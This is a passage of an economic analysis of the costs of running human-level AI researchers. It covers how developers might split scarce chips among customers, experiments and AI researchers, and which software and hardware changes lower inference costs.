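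The two-dollar figure describes sales of existing products, which most customers buy because they are cheap compared with human work. Few would pay $3,000 for an hour of work that a person does for $300. The exceptions would be companies with huge bills. An airline that spends $10 billion a year on fuel could pay $6 million for an AI researcher and break even if it cut one year's fuel bill by 0.06%. A developer might earn more by selling its first AI researchers to a few such customers than by keeping them all.

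In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader case for selling. They argue that people overestimate how much research and development contributes to economic growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and adding publicly funded research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

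Erdil and Barnett then compare what AI could add by doing research with what it could add by doing everything else. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. They estimate that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Companies also capture only part of the value of their research, because competitors and customers benefit too. Erdil and Barnett conclude that developers will make more money by automating ordinary office work than by building brilliant AI researchers.

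Sales so far support their view of where the money is. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Savings of a few percent on inference are small by comparison.

But a developer can get most of its income from customers and still run AI researchers. American firms spend about $1 trillion a year on research and $5 trillion on capital, by Erdil and Barnett's own figures, even though a dollar spent on research may do less for growth at the average company than a dollar spent on equipment. The fifty researchers in the example need 1.5% of one company's inference budget. Whether to run them depends on how much that share would earn if used for research rather than for customers, which can't be determined from national averages.

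The point about benefits leaking to others is also weaker here. A developer pays to run its own models, so if it makes them cheaper to run, it keeps the whole saving at first. Competition may later pass some of it on to customers. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, though growth in usage far outweighed this. If rivals force prices down anyway, a developer has even more reason to reduce its costs.

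Erdil and Barnett also argue that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs, because research takes much more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform need abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The rest call for laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long projects.

AI research fits this argument less well than medicine does. It is computer work that tests can often check, and one good idea can make up for many failed attempts. Developers also know the work well and have years of their own code and experiments to train an AI on. Long projects still require planning and judgment, and OpenAI's agents still depended on people for both in 2026. But an AI could help find savings long before it could do everything a researcher does.

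Erdil and Barnett's comparison is also most convincing when AI is cheap enough to do ordinary jobs. At $3,000 an hour it is too expensive for them, so the developer is choosing between using its chips for its own research and using them to run cheaper models for paying customers.

A developer may also have reasons to do research beyond the money it would save. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan built around "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Companies list many dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the claim fits how OpenAI behaves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its researchers' use of agents has grown faster than that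 of its other teams.

Improving a model can also be worth more than making it cheaper to run. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so monthly revenue was growing by about $600 million each month. If AI researchers had brought all of that growth forward by a month, and the lead had lasted a year, the company would have gained about $7 billion in sales, with perhaps half left after paying for computing. That would cover fifty AI researchers at a cost ratio of 100. At a ratio of 1,000, they would have to bring the growth forward by about eight months. The estimate is generous, because some of the growth may have had other causes and rivals might catch up. The potential revenue also gives the developer a reason to use its AI researchers to develop new abilities instead of reducing running costs.

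## Dividing scarce chips among AI researchers, experiments and customers

A developer may not be able to get more chips this month at any reasonable price. Until new ones arrive, every AI researcher it runs uses chips that could otherwise serve customers, train the next model or run experiments. An AI researcher can save more than it costs and still be a poor use of chips if an experiment on the same chips would have been worth more.

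### The rule for the best split

In the best split, the last chip given to each use adds the same value. If the last chip running AI researchers adds more than the last chip serving customers, the developer gains by moving chips from customers to AI researchers until the two are equal. Moving chips narrows the difference because a sensible developer runs its most promising experiments and serves its best-paying customers first, so each further chip in a use adds less. But if even the first chip in some use would add less than the last chip elsewhere, that use should get none.

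Suppose a developer has six blocks of 10,000 chips. Leaving training aside, each block adds the following value in a year, in millions of dollars:

| | Customers | Experiments | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 500 | 600 | 350 |
| Second block | 400 | 450 | 200 |
| Third block | 300 | 325 | 100 |

The developer should give three blocks of chips to experiments, two to customers and one to AI researchers. The AI researchers' block adds $350 million, while a third block for customers would add $300 million. If each AI researcher needed twice as many chips, a block would run half as many of them and add perhaps $200 million, so the developer should run none. If each needed half as many chips, the first block would run twice as many and add $550 million, but AI researchers would still get only one block.

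Real developers can estimate with any confidence only the value of the chips that serve customers, which they can base on sales. The value of an experiment depends on what it finds, so managers have to guess what chips are worth when they run experiments or AI researchers.

### The argument for running no copies

Inference Magazine argues that a developer should at first use no chips to run AI researchers, because experiments are the scarcer input. It quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thought that work on the company's Gemini models would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". It also points out that a developer spends billions of dollars on chips for experiments, but at most a few million on a human researcher. A developer with idle chips would quickly hire people to use them, so a well-run developer already has more ideas than it can test.

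When chips are scarce, testing a new researcher's ideas means testing fewer of someone else's. Even a human recruit leaves fewer experiments for the company's best people, and an AI recruit also needs chips to run. If the AI's ideas are only as good as theirs, the developer loses experiments and gains nothing. On this view, a developer would never use ideas that are only 90% as good as the best human ones.

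The conclusion follows if an AI researcher contributes only ideas, but researchers also write code, repair failed runs and interpret results, which can make each experiment worth more. Suppose an experiment costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of failing because of a bug. An AI review that costs $3,000 and catches half of such bugs saves $10,000 on average, even if the AI never has an original idea. Inference Magazine doubts that faster coding would help much, because Douglas described the job as largely working out why promising ideas fail. But that is also labor, and an AI that did it as well as a person would save experiments too.

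Douglas's guess can serve as a rough test of the argument. If ten times the computing power gives five times the progress, then progress grows with computing power raised to the power 0.7. Suppose also that doubling both chips and researchers would double progress. Then:

progress = (chips for experiments)^0.7 × (number of researchers)^0.3

Economists dispute the formula's assumption that extra researchers can partly make up for fewer experiments. For example, a developer might have 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips to divide between experiments and AI researchers, with each AI researcher as good as an average member of staff.

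| Chips per AI researcher | Best number of AI researchers | Share of the chips they use | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | none |
| 20 | 800 | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 2,300 | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 29,300 | 29% | 118% |

If each copy of the AI needs 50 chips, the developer should run none, as Inference Magazine says. If each needs 10, it should run 2,300, even though they are no better than the people it already employs. The break-even point is 43 chips per copy. In general, the first AI researcher is worth running if it needs less than about 43% of the chips the developer uses for experiments per human researcher.

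For a company the size of OpenAI, this threshold is high. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 goes to experiments and the company has 2,000 researchers, it spends $12.5 million per researcher on experiments, and an AI researcher breaks even at a cost of about $5.4 million a year. That is nine times the $600,000 cost of Greenblatt's human expert. An AI with a cost ratio of 10 would need a further 11% cut in its running cost to meet the threshold. With 4,000 researchers the threshold would be a cost ratio of 4.5, and with 1,000 it would be 18.

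So the zero-copies argument may hold for the first human-level systems, but only until they become somewhat cheaper. The human staff could bring the cost down that far, or the developer's computing budget could outgrow its staff and raise the threshold. Inference Magazine itself makes exceptions for AI researchers that are very cheap to run and for those that predict the results of experiments better than people do, since a developer with good predictions can skip experiments that would fail.

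### How developers have divided their chips

The argument also depends on how many chips experiments already get. Inference Magazine guessed that a developer uses about 60% of its computing power to serve customers and only 10% for experiments. If AI researchers took 5% of all the chips, all from experiments, they would halve the number of experiments. By the formula above, progress would drop 38% before counting the AIs' contribution.

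By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion, or 26% of the total, on inference. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The other $4.5 billion of research and development spending, two thirds of its total computing spending, paid for experiments, basic research, training data written by models, and unreleased models. Taking 5% of the chips from a pool that large would lower progress by about 5%, so AI researchers would have far less lost progress to make up.

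These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research computing over two years. Customers' share has probably risen since, to the roughly 44% estimated above for 2025.

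Final training runs also account for a minority of spending on research and development computing at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that both companies filed before listing their shares. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on such computing in a year and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, so the pattern isn't limited to giant companies. Denain and Wu caution that spending overstates experiments' share of the computation performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone fixes a bug.

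### AI 2027's forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within three years. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how the leading developer would divide its computing power over that period.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
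| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The 2024 column puts all research and development at 65%, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of 74%, but assigns most of that share to training runs. Some of the difference is probably due to labeling, because Epoch AI counted a run as training only if it was the final run of a model that OpenAI made public.

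In the forecast, AI researchers never get more than 6% of the chips. By late 2027 there are so many of them that adding more would help little, while experiments are in short supply. The developer therefore gives experiments nearly six times as much computing power as the AIs that design them. The scarcity of experiments limits the number of AI researchers without reducing it to zero, which is a milder version of Inference Magazine's argument. The forecast also puts more weight on experiments than Douglas's guess does. When AI researchers are very cheap, the formula above gives them up to 30% of the chips they share with experiments, and Dean gives them 15%.

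The low share is possible only because each of Dean's AI researchers needs fewer than two chips. Six percent of the developer's chips comes to about a million H100s, which run 600,000 copies. If an AI instead cost ten times as much as a $300-an-hour expert, it would cost $3,000 an hour, enough to rent 1,500 H100s at $2 an hour each. The same million chips would then run about 670 copies, which could do the work of some 2,800 people if they ran around the clock.

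### A few expert runs or many cheap ones

Once a developer has set chips aside for AI researchers, one choice it faces is whether to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and many copies can share one reading. Serving fewer copies at a time makes each one faster but wastes more of the chip's capacity. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialized chips he expects by 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies work 30 times as quickly, but together they produce about a fifteenth as many tokens.

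The developer can also choose between a costly expert system and a cheaper, weaker model that makes many attempts. Suppose an expert run costs $1,000 and solves a problem half the time, while a cheap run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time. If a free automatic test can recognize a correct answer, each success costs an average of $2,000 with the expert and $500 with the cheap model. If checking each answer takes a $100 experiment, those averages rise to $2,200 and $5,500, because the expert needs two experiments per success and the cheap model needs 50. The expert becomes the cheaper choice once a check costs more than about $31.

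So a shortage of experiments favors running a few very good AI researchers over running many. Cheap models are better suited to work where a test takes seconds, such as speeding up a piece of code. Even there, a cheap model may fail every time if it lacks an ability the problem requires.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, is the most detailed public record of a developer using its own AI for research. It is the source of the figures given earlier, more than $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 for the 90th percentile. Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

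OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of all lengths, though people still often had to step in on the longer ones. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown a lot, so agents may not have caused the record.

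The report also shows that chips can move quickly between uses. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other work waiting, which is consistent with chips being scarce. But the chips all stayed within research, so the episode is little help in judging how OpenAI weighs research against customers. Chips moved less easily after the July shutdown of OpenAI's training service, when reinforcement learning computing fell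 sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

A follow-up in November showed much heavier use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 a day in October, and that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. In a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 people surveyed would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This compares having agents with having none, so it doesn't measure the value of the last chip given to agents.

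OpenAI was running all these agents even though their ideas were mostly worse than its researchers' own. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' judgment, complained of "AI slop", and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. OpenAI still found the agents worth the chips they used as engineers and assistants, which is evidence against the strict version of the zero-copies argument. The agents may be starting to contribute ideas too. Researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

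In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trends that allow the growth rate to change partway through the data, and the monthly doubling describes only the most recent part. The median rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which is consistent with that rate.

### What list prices leave out

These dollar figures are at list prices, not what OpenAI pays, although Fortune (2026) described the $600 as "computing costs" and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrote of researchers running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. If running a model costs a twelfth of the list price, as in the rough estimate for 2025 above, the median researcher in August used about $50 of computing a day.

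The difference affects what share of OpenAI's chips its agents appear to use. Suppose 2,000 researchers each use an average of $10,000 a day at list prices, since heavy users pull the average well above the median. Over 250 working days, that comes to $5 billion, or 10% of a $50 billion computing budget. At a twelfth of the price, it is about $420 million, or 0.8%. Dean's forecast of 4% for 2026 lies between the two. If the true share is 0.8%, OpenAI has hardly had to choose between agents and experiments so far. But if use kept doubling every month, the share would pass 10% in about four months.

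Spending at list prices can also grow when researchers switch to a model that costs more per token, even if they use no more tokens. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that a jump in late July came when OpenAI's researchers got access to GPT-6 Astra. The number of chips in use may therefore have grown more slowly than spending.

In other ways, list prices understate what agents use. They cover an agent's tokens but not the experiments it starts, which made up most of the cost in METR's speedrun test. Monitoring agents for dangerous behavior adds about 20% to the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI. Running time is no better a measure of work done, because six hours spent on a mistaken approach count the same as six hours spent solving the problem.

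## What the cost of running a model consists of, and which parts software can change

An AI researcher with a cost ratio of 10 has to become ten times cheaper to match people. How much of that saving software can deliver depends on where the money goes:

cost of a task = number of tokens × chip time per token × price of chip time

Better models and better code can reduce the number of tokens used and the chip time per token. The price of chip time depends on hardware, buildings and electricity.

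For each token, a chip has to load the parameters in use from memory and do about two arithmetic operations on each one. It can load and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the token takes.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. The chip loads each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. Generating an answer is less efficient because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model has to produce them one at a time, and the chip has to load the parameters again for each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a chip does only one or two operations per byte loaded while generating an answer. An H100 could do about 300 in the time it takes to load a byte, so its arithmetic circuits are idle almost all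 the time.

Developers reduce this waste by batching, in which many conversations share each loading of the parameters.

The system also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. These results are called the key-value cache. The chip has to load the cache for each new token, and the cache grows with the length of the conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip has to load per conversation.

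### A worked example

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on a machine with eight H100s. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts each chip's top speed at 10^15 operations a second and its memory speed at 3.3 terabytes a second, and assumes that software reaches 70% of the first and 75% of the second in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, the machine costs $16 an hour.

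The machine takes 7.1 milliseconds to load the model's 140 gigabytes and 0.025 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single conversation and almost no context, generating a million tokens costs $31. The machine could do the arithmetic for about 280 conversations in the time it takes to load the model once. Running that many together lowers the cost to $0.11 per million tokens, which is the cost of the arithmetic alone. Reading a prompt costs about the same per token.

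To produce each token, the machine must also load the conversation's cache. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of similar size, caches 327 kilobytes per token of context, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). After 8,000 tokens, the cache is 2.6 gigabytes, and loading it takes about five times as long as the arithmetic for one token. After 100,000 tokens it is 33 gigabytes, and only 15 caches of that size fit in the machine's memory beside the model.

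| Conversations at once | Almost no context | 8,000 tokens of context | 100,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31 | $32 | $39 |
| 15 | $2.10 | $2.70 | $9.40 |
| 190 | $0.17 | $0.75 | does not fit |

The table gives the cost of writing a million tokens. An agent doing research reads files, runs tests and builds up a long context, so its costs are closer to those in the right-hand column.

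The example leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging data with each other. Erdil's full model includes it and gives $0.52 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 127 conversations on eight chips, compared with $0.25 from the simple calculation. Real services have similar costs. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours on chips that would rent for $87,072. That is $0.52 per million tokens, including the cost of reading prompts.

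Large batches also make each conversation slower. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a page of test results from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, but only 74 when each user receives 50 tokens a second. A developer that can wait for results can therefore run its AI researchers far more cheaply than a service can run the same model for customers who expect quick replies.

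### The software levers

Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out each step on the chip. Better kernels keep the chip's circuits and memory busier, up to the limit of the hardware. If the existing code reaches 40% of a chip's memory speed and 75% is the practical maximum, new kernels can make generation at most 1.9 times faster. Gains can be much larger when the existing software is poor. SemiAnalysis found that engineers raised the performance of DeepSeek V4 on AMD's chips more than 100-fold within 26 days of the model's release.

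AI can already write good kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written versions of selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. If those parts took half the running time, the whole model would run at most 1.3 times as fast.

Storing numbers at lower precision reduces the data to load. Moving from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model's parameters need, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. In Erdil's cost model, the change reduces the cost of running Llama 3 70B from $0.51 to $0.27 per million tokens. But coarser rounding can make the model less accurate, and the precision of a model already at 4 bits can be halved only twice more before each parameter is a single bit.

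Many large models have most of their parameters divided into groups called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. If a model uses one expert in 32, the arithmetic for those parameters falls 32-fold. Memory traffic falls less when a chip serves many conversations at once, because different conversations need different experts. By Erdil's formula, a chip serving one conversation loads 3% of the experts, but with 32 conversations it loads 64% of them, and with 256 nearly all. To get the full benefit, a developer needs a batch about 32 times as large as for an ordinary model, spread over many chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes such a system on 96 H100s, which generated output tokens at a cost of $0.20 per million, about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price.

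Distillation replaces the whole model with a smaller one. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic and parameter loading. The developer has to pay for new training and risks losing the ability that made the original worth running. No one knows how far a human-level AI researcher could be shrunk before that happened, so the maximum saving from distillation is the least certain of these software changes.

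Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together, much as it would read a prompt. The large model accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token. With the right rule for choosing the replacement, the output has exactly the same distribution as text the large model writes alone.

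If the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, a draft of four yields about three tokens per check, and a draft of unlimited length would yield only five on average. Erdil estimates that drafting makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost per token and doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter version. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a 1.8-times speedup from predicting one extra token. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), gives a larger figure, a three- to fivefold reduction in cost per token. They may be comparing costs at a fixed speed for each user, in which case faster generation also allows larger batches.

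Developers can shrink the cache too. DeepSeek-V3 compresses it to 70 kilobytes per token, about a fifth of Qwen's 327. With 100,000 tokens of context, that would reduce the cost in the worked example from $9.40 to about $2. But developers have to build this compression in during training, so it usually arrives with the next model.

Keeping the cache between requests also saves work. If an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each one, a system that rereads the whole context every time reads 2.55 million tokens. A system that keeps the cache reads 100,000. DeepSeek's service took 56% of its input tokens from a stored cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* notes that the share is higher for coding agents, since most of each request repeats earlier context. Keeping the cache reduces only the cost of reading, and at most it eliminates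 repeated reading.

Better scheduling reduces the time chips sit idle. Many services now process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, because the two kinds of work need different hardware. If chips are busy 60% of the time, perfect scheduling would cut costs by 40%.

Finally, a model can learn to reason more briefly. If the context is mostly the model's own reasoning, halving the number of tokens cuts the cost by more than half, because the cache is shorter too. Writing 50,000 tokens from an empty context requires a quarter as much cache loading as writing 100,000. Reasoning could perhaps be made much shorter, since by the estimate given earlier, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person would. But a model that depends on inference scaling for its ability needs some of those tokens to succeed, so it can't cut its reasoning freely.

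### Which gains multiply and which overlap

Gains multiply when they reduce different factors in the cost of a task. Halving the tokens and halving the chip time per token cuts the cost to a quarter. Gains overlap when they use up the same idle capacity, as the worked example shows with 8,000 tokens of context and the machine's memory always full:

| | Memory time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Cost per million tokens |
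|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.169 ms | 0.025 ms | $0.75 |
| With 8-bit numbers | 0.074 ms | 0.0125 ms | $0.33 |
| With a DeepSeek-sized cache as well | 0.016 ms | 0.0125 ms | $0.07 |

The two changes together make the model about 11 times cheaper. Each one shrinks the data to load, and the freed memory makes room for more conversations. (The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because DeepSeek's compression requires extra arithmetic.)

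Drafting would have helped the original model a great deal, because the chips' arithmetic circuits were idle 85% of the time. After the other two changes, the circuits are idle only about a fifth of the time. Checking four drafted tokens to gain three would then take more arithmetic than the chips can spare, and the cost would rise slightly. In practice, too, drafting helps less when the chips are busier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports speedups of 1.25 to 2.11 times from drafting with the Qwen3.5 models. The speedup is largest for a single conversation and shrinks as more conversations share the chip.

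Distillation overlaps with drafting too, since a small model gains less from having an even smaller one draft for it. It may also reduce the savings from shorter reasoning, if the smaller model needs more tokens to solve the same problem.

An 11-fold gain would more than close a tenfold affordability gap, but the first human-level system won't start from the top row of the table. DeepSeek-V3 already combined 8-bit numbers, experts, a compressed cache and drafting in 2024, and a developer able to build a human-level AI will have used these methods from the start. Most of a further tenfold saving would therefore have to come from distillation, shorter reasoning or methods nobody has found yet.

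### Why faster matrix multiplication doesn't lower the bill

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and other researchers have since proved the same bound in other ways. In November OpenAI released a preprint with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

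The exponent 2.25 describes only how the work grows as n increases. The actual number of operations is n^2.25 multiplied by a constant. For n = 10,000, about the width of the matrices in a large model, n³ is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so the new method is slower at this size if its constant is above 1,000. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be brought as close to 2.25 as desired, and called it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

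Even a practical algorithm for faster multiplication would do little to reduce the cost of writing tokens. In the original version of the worked example, memory access takes almost seven times as long as arithmetic. If the arithmetic took no time, a million tokens would still cost $0.75. Faster multiplication would help more with reading prompts and with training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

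Researchers who want faster matrix multiplication in practice work with small matrices of fixed size. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of the usual 64. This method needs 204 other operations, mostly additions, compared with 48 for the ordinary method. It saves time only if each entry is a large block of numbers, which takes much longer to multiply than to add. The paper leaves tests of actual speed to future work.

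### What the hardware sets

Memory is the hardest part of the hardware to improve. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but their memory became only 17 times faster. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips also became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of speed. Ordinary computer memory roughly halved in price between 2022 and 2025, though all memory prices surged in 2026. Faster circuits can't make up for slow memory. In simulations reported in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), raising a chip's clock speed made text generation faster only up to the limit set by the chip's memory.

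Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, better chips alone would take almost six years to close a tenfold gap. The estimate uses the peak speeds that manufacturers list, and real gains can be much larger. By that measure, Nvidia's GB200 gives about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the cost of running the DeepSeek R1 model as $0.082 per million tokens on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100. Part of that sevenfold difference probably comes from the GB200 system's fast links between 72 chips, which suit a model with many experts.

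The price of a chip also includes its seller's profit. Google, which designs its own chips and pays manufacturers to build them, gets about 2.5 times as much listed performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300. A developer can gain some of this advantage by designing its own chip.

Electricity is a small part of the cost, but its supply firmly limits how many chips can run. If a chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, an hour of power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.12, or 6% of a $2 chip-hour. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is short of power for its data centers rather than money or floor space. If so, the number of AI researchers it can run depends on how many tokens it gets from each megawatt, which better software also increases.

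New capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI gives these typical lead times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Some of these times can shrink. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI suggests that companies could apply for permits before they have raised the money. AI could help with designs, plans and paperwork now, while robots that speed up construction are more speculative. But better planning doesn't shorten the 12 to 18 months it takes to get the machines needed for a factory upgrade, which come mostly from the Dutch company ASML.

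### Jalapeño

The best public example of AI shortening hardware work is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. According to OpenAI's June announcement (2026), the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send a finished design to the factory. A summary line in the announcement describes this less precisely as "developed from design to production in nine months".

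The whole project takes much longer than the nine months of design. Shan and colleagues report that work began in mid-2024 and that tape-out came about 16 months later, in November 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI had only engineering samples. It planned to install the first chips by the end of the year, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the planned production to arrive late in 2027, about three and a half years after work began. Even if AI had cut the design time to nothing, most of the production would still have come two years after tape-out.

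OpenAI credits its models with exploring possible designs and speeding up testing, but it does not estimate how long the design would have taken without them, so the time saved is unclear. It told SemiAnalysis that AI had reduced the area of two kinds of arithmetic circuit by 8% and 10%. These savings are useful, but they apply to parts of the chip and are far smaller than the gain from a new generation of hardware.

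In OpenAI's tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. SemiAnalysis staff watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run their full set, which includes long coding sessions that resemble an AI researcher's work. They considered Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin a fairer comparison. Jalapeño produced about as many tokens per dollar as Vera Rubin without using drafting, so its costs may still fall. Part of its cost advantage comes from Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

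Once the chip existed, AI helped with its software on a much shorter timescale. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to get three models outside the original plan running fast on the chip within two months. In some settings, Shan and colleagues saw the chip's throughput more than double in less than two weeks.

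## How fast running costs fall without human-level AI

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply for years, mostly through the work of human researchers. Savings from research by human-level AI matter only to the extent that they exceed this decline. Suppose the AI's running cost falls tenfold in its first year. If people alone would have cut it threefold, the AI's research contributed a further factor of about 3.3, and if they would have cut it tenfold, it contributed nothing.

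### Building a constant-performance price

Developers seldom change a model's price after release. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the list prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that they fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the fall in cost comes from new models that do what older ones did for less money. To measure it, researchers track the constant-performance price, which is the lowest cost of reaching a chosen benchmark score.

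For each model, they multiply the number of tokens it used per question by the price per token to get a price per question. At each date, they pick the model that reaches the score at the lowest price. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time, and the slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. (They call it o3, but the model OpenAI released that month was o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate Epoch AI found across its benchmarks, so a single example like this is a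 poor basis for a forecast.

The price per token can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more in practice, which implies that it used about seven times as many tokens.

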